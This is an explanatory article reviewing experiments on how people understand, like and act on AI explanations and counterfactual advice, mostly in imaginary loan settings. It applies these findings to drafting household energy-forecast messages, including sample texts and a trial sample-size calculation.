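A household may misread, resent or ignore an explanation even if it is accurate and recommends only changes the household can make. Researchers have tested how much people like various explanations, how well they understand them and, less often, what they do with them. Most of these experiments are about imaginary loans. The explanations people like best don't always lead to the best decisions.

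### Looking for something to change

When something goes wrong, people tend to think about what somebody could have done differently. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews experiments on this tendency. In one, by Girotto and colleagues, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife dying. Four events had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his decision to stop at a bar. Asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to undo a stop he was forced to make, such as one caused by an asthma attack.

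A household with a high forecast will probably do the same and look for something it did, even if the weather had a much larger effect. Other experiments in Miller's review suggest how this could go wrong. McCloy and Byrne found that people were more likely to name an action as a cause if they disapproved of it, such as stopping for a burger on the way home. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine how a fatal car crash could have been avoided. Those who took the side of the victim's family mostly changed the victim's actions, while those who took the side of the other driver's family more often changed the other driver's. A tenant and a landlord who read the same forecast might therefore blame different things.

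*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, draws on interviews with 32 such people. They looked at cards showing different types of explanation for four kinds of AI system, including one that predicts house prices and one that predicts diabetes risk. They picked the cards that would help them most with a particular goal, such as checking a prediction or improving it.

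Everyone understood the bar chart of attributions immediately, and participants picked it in 143 of 248 cases. But some read it as a list of causes, usually when they wanted to improve the prediction. One participant saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and planned to change what they ate instead of going to the gym every day. The same reasoning would fail completely in the heated house, because the weather has the longest bar and the setpoint has none.

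Two other cards were more useful for improving a result. One was a curve showing how the prediction changes with a single input. A participant pointed out that more exercise would do little for someone on the flat part of the curve. The other was a counterfactual. In the house-price task, participants imagined deciding whether to renovate or to replace appliances to raise their home's value, and one said the counterfactual was the only card that showed them something they could do. Others confused it with an attribution because both cards highlighted certain inputs.

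Some participants also wanted suggestions that fitted their budget or habits, so *EUCA* proposes letting users restrict counterfactuals to inputs they can control and set their own limits.

### Which explanations people like

People usually respond better to advice about what to change than to a reason alone. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had rejected their application for a home loan. One bank gave no explanation. Two gave a reason, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient monthly income. The other two recommended a change that would improve the applicant's chances next time, either a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan.

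Participants rated their reactions to each letter on five-point scales. The table shows the average differences.

| Rating | Any explanation, compared with none | Recommended change, compared with a reason | Smaller loan, compared with higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| How actionable the explanation is | +1.71 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| How attractive the bank is | +0.87 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| Fairness of the decision | +1.05 | +0.32 | +0.16 (not significant) |
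| Quality of the explanation | +1.42 | +0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Fairness of the procedure | +0.71 | +0.10 | 0.00 (not significant) |

Giving any explanation made the biggest difference. Recommending a change helped further, although it hardly affected how fair the procedure seemed. The recommendations also revealed more about how the system worked than the reasons did, which may be partly why participants liked them.

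Langer and Valera expected people to prefer the advice to ask for a smaller loan, since that is easier than earning more. Participants did find it more actionable, but it made the bank less attractive to them. In hindsight, Langer and Valera thought this made sense because people have a reason for the amount they request. A household also has a reason for heating to 21 °C. It may find the advice to lower the thermostat easy to follow and still resent it, especially if the advice doesn't acknowledge the cold weather.

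They also warn that someone who follows the advice and still fails could react particularly badly. They didn't test this, but the risk is a good reason for an energy company not to exaggerate savings.

### Whether people say they would act

Search methods usually look for the smallest change that gives the desired result, on the assumption that people are more likely to make it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants gave details of their jobs, education and housing for an imaginary application. Two weeks later they learned that an AI system had refused it, and received five plans for getting approval. The shortest plans changed one input and the longest changed more than ten.

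Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The analysis covers 1,738 ratings and leaves out 72 plans that included a change the participant considered impossible.

Neither the number nor the size of the changes affected how reasonable a plan seemed as an explanation. Some people distrusted very small changes. One person was told that they would have got the loan with a university degree instead of a junior college degree, and wrote "That's it?" Another person's plan included rising from ordinary employee to company president, and they found the explanation entirely reasonable because the two careers were so different.

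People were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as plans grew, but levelled off beyond a certain point. Shortening a very long plan slightly would therefore achieve little, but cutting it to one or two small steps might help.

The scepticism about small changes may partly come from the experiment's design. Everyone was refused under a hidden rule that capped requests at a quarter of annual income, because they had all asked for a third. The researchers deliberately left income out of the plans, so no plan mentioned the real reason for the refusal. Participants also only said what they would do. Getting a degree is a much bigger commitment than turning down a thermostat, so households could lose interest at quite a different point.

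### What people understand

A counterfactual usually gives one new value for each input, such as a setpoint of 19 °C. A resident may wonder whether 19.5 °C would also be low enough. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared single values with ranges in an experiment on imaginary loans with 252 US adults. For example, one group read that an income of $854 would lead to approval, and another that any income from $412 to $1,013 would. Each group saw its explanations as a table, as sentences or as a chart.

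The participants answered twelve questions. Some asked which change would get an application approved, some whether a new application would succeed, and some which input of an approved application would be the riskiest to change slightly.

| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| People's rating of their own understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
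| Confident answers, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Whether people saw a table, sentences or a chart had no clear effect on their understanding. Those with charts took 6.0 minutes in total, compared with 8.2 minutes for those with sentences.

Of the 125 people given single values, 45 said they assumed that an application close to the example would probably succeed, which isn't guaranteed. The test favours ranges, since they contain more information and many questions were about applications other than the example. But residents will also often want to depart from the example they are given, by adjusting the advice a little.

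For the household with a limit of 42 kWh, a message could recommend "up to 16 hours of heating at up to 20 °C". Under the simple heating formula, every combination within those ranges meets the limit. With a trained model, the program would first have to check that this is true across the whole range.

Giving people more control over explanations doesn't necessarily help them understand more. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) had 64 students, mostly on technical courses, explore counterfactuals for half an hour. The data were artificial, with inputs called A to E. One group had sliders that could make changes to an input more or less likely, or exclude the input. For a second group, the computer set the sliders at random, and for a third they stayed fixed. All three groups could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked.

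| Average score | Fixed settings | Random settings | Settings chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The differences in measured understanding and in satisfaction with the explanations were small enough to be due to chance. The students with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings, but they found the task more demanding and frustrating. They also excluded inputs in a third of their settings, perhaps to make the task simpler.

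The inputs had no meaning, so no student had a personal reason to exclude one, as a tenant who can't add insulation does. The result therefore counts against giving residents a panel of sliders, but not against asking them once which changes are impossible.

### What people do with the advice

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied decisions as well as preferences. Their participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The counsellor had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and might be evicted.

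The system that produced the explanations had information about the students' skills but not the timetable. Its advice sometimes fitted the timetable, but in other cases following it took three semesters when another choice of courses would have taken two. An energy app is in a similar position if it lacks information about when a resident works or where the baby sleeps.

Three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people, compared other explanations with a plain list of the three most important skills in order. The table gives the result for the other explanation first and the list second. The number of semesters covers only successful plans in cases where the advice clashed with the timetable.

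| Explanation compared with the list | Successful plans | Semesters needed | Share who preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.90 and 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of importance | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.62 and 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.95 and 2.36 | 75% |

About three quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation each time, but the plain list led to faster plans when the advice clashed with the timetable. Most people given a counterfactual followed it closely, even when this meant an extra semester for the student. People given the list more often looked for courses that were available sooner.

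Counterfactuals also had advantages. When a single counterfactual fitted the timetable, people made slightly faster plans with it than with the list. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate considerably. If only one of the two fitted the timetable, people usually chose it, and they needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with the list.

This doesn't mean a household should get a ranked list of SHAP scores. The internship model was a weighted sum, and the list ranked the skills by their weights, so an extra course helped most in the skill at the top. In the heated house, a SHAP ranking would put the weather first and give the setpoint zero. The equivalent of the internship list would be the saving from each change: 2.75 kWh for every hour less and 2.25 kWh for every degree less. A resident who can't follow the recommended plan could use these figures to make another.

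### From loans to heating

Some of these findings probably apply to energy better than others. People are likely to read a bar chart or a range much the same way whether it concerns a loan or a heating bill, but ratings of a bank's fairness are less relevant to a forecast that is high because of the weather. A refused loan is also a serious, one-off event, whereas a load forecast can arrive every day and concern a saving of one or two euros. A household that would follow good advice once may stop reading daily advice before winter ends.

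The evidence from energy users is more limited, but it partly agrees with these findings. The Swedish households that Zapico and colleagues interviewed were willing to move some chores, but not others, to sunny hours, which supports suggesting steps that people find acceptable.

Customers of papernest, a French company that helps households choose and manage energy contracts, apparently tested their estimates by entering a different floor area and expected the result to change. A model that ignores small changes to the setpoint could cause the same confusion.

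Neither study measured how much electricity people saved because of an explanation, and the comparison of thermostats in Michigan and other states covered only the settings.

A supplier could test how messages affect consumption by randomly assigning customers to receive the forecast alone, the forecast with the reasons for it, or the forecast with both the reasons and recommended steps. It would then compare meter readings across the three groups, including those of customers who never opened the messages.

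Such a trial needs many homes because the savings are likely to be small. Suppose the average home uses 1,000 kWh a month and the messages save 2%, or 20 kWh. Suppose also that, after an adjustment for each home's consumption in the previous winter, the remaining differences between homes have a standard deviation of 200 kWh. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

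2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200 / 20)² ≈ 1,570 households

If the messages saved only 1%, each group would need four times as many.

### A message for the heated house

Until such trials settle the matter, a supplier can use the existing evidence to write a reasonable message. The household in the example plans to heat for 18 hours at 21 °C on a day when it will be −1 °C outside. Electricity costs 32 cents per kWh. A tenant might receive this message the evening before:

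> Tomorrow your heating will probably use about 50 kWh. About 20 kWh of this is because it will be −1 °C outside instead of 8 °C. To use less, you could heat for 16 hours instead of 18, for example by starting an hour later and stopping an hour earlier. This would save about 5.5 kWh (probably between 3 and 8 kWh), or €1.76. Or you could set the thermostat to 19 °C instead of 21 °C, which would save about 4.5 kWh (probably between 2 and 7 kWh), or €1.44. You can also choose something in between. Each hour less saves about 2.75 kWh, and each degree less saves about 2.25 kWh, as long as you leave the other setting as it is. If one of these steps is impossible for you, you can select it and it will not appear again.

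The message mentions the cold because people otherwise tend to look for a cause in their own behaviour. The 20 kWh figure compares two days with the same heating plan, so the resident doesn't have to understand how an attribution divides interactions among inputs. The sentence about the weather is separate from the advice and comes before it, because some participants in *EUCA* treated a list of important inputs as a list of things to change.

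Two steps seem a sensible number to suggest. Tominaga and colleagues found that people were most willing to act on the smallest plans, and in the internship experiment two alternatives led to more successful plans than the list did. The message offers the steps as alternatives, so a household can save something by following just one. It also explains how to shorten the heating, because Singh and colleagues found in their trials that explicit recommendations were better than counterfactuals at helping people identify the steps of an action.

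The savings per hour and per degree are meant for residents whose circumstances the app doesn't know, like the counsellors with an awkward timetable. They also show whether 19.5 °C would help, which a single recommended value does not.

It is less clear how to present the uncertainty. Some participants in *EUCA* preferred a range to a single number, while others thought a wide range made the prediction less trustworthy, and many had trouble with the idea of a margin of error. The message therefore gives one number, then a range in ordinary words.

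The thermostat range comes from the six-week coin-toss trial described earlier, so it applies to an average day, and tomorrow's saving could fall outside it. The range for shorter heating is invented. If nobody has measured the savings in this home, the message should give figures for similar homes and label them as such.

None of the experiments tested whether including amounts of money in an explanation helps. Doing so seems useful here because a resident has to decide whether an hour of warmth is worth 88 cents.

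An owner could receive the same message about tomorrow, since the thermostat works in the same way for both. Insulation belongs in a separate message, perhaps once a month, because nobody can install it overnight and a longer list might make the small steps less attractive. For an owner, it might read:

> Better insulation could cut your home's heat loss by about 40%. On a day like tomorrow, this would save about 20 kWh without making your home cooler. On an 8 °C day with 16 hours of heating, it would save about 10 kWh. An energy adviser can check these figures before you ask for quotes.

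The tenant's version would give the same savings but a different step:

> Your landlord could cut your home's heat loss by about 40% with better insulation. On a day like tomorrow, this would save about 20 kWh. You can send this estimate to your landlord, or use it to compare homes if you move.

### When nothing useful can be changed

Suppose another household in the same kind of house has a newborn baby. It heats for 16 hours at 19 °C and has told the app that it can't go lower on either. Its forecast for tomorrow is 40 kWh, compared with 22 kWh on a day at 8 °C. The message could be:

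> Tomorrow your heating will probably use about 40 kWh. About 18 kWh of this is because it will be −1 °C outside instead of 8 °C. You are already heating as little as your limits allow, so there is nothing you need to change. If your limits or the details of your home are out of date, you can correct them here. If you are worried about the bill, you can ask about a payment plan or help with heating costs.

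An "even if" statement, which researchers call a *semifactual*, might reassure a household, but *Even if Explanations* (2023) reports that semifactuals make people less likely to see a choice as the cause of an outcome and discourage them from questioning the outcome. In experiments by McCloy and Byrne, people read about a man called Philip who had a reaction to a dessert. They saw his choice as more of a cause when told that another dessert would have prevented the reaction, and as less of one when told that he would have had the reaction even with another dessert.

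That can be kind to a household that can't reduce its consumption. But the true statement "Even if you lowered the thermostat to 19 °C, you would still use far more than on a mild day" could easily persuade the household that heats to 21 °C not to make the change, although it would save 4.5 kWh. It could also discourage a customer from checking whether the supplier has recorded the right floor area. An app should therefore use such statements only when it has checked the permitted changes and found none worth making, and it should still show how to correct the data.

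An app whose model has only fixed inputs can't estimate how a household's actions would change its consumption. Reporting that nothing can be changed would be misleading, because the household may have options that the model leaves out. A more accurate message would be: "This forecast uses only the weather, the calendar and your past consumption, so it cannot show how much you would save by changing your heating. Turning down the thermostat usually saves energy in winter."
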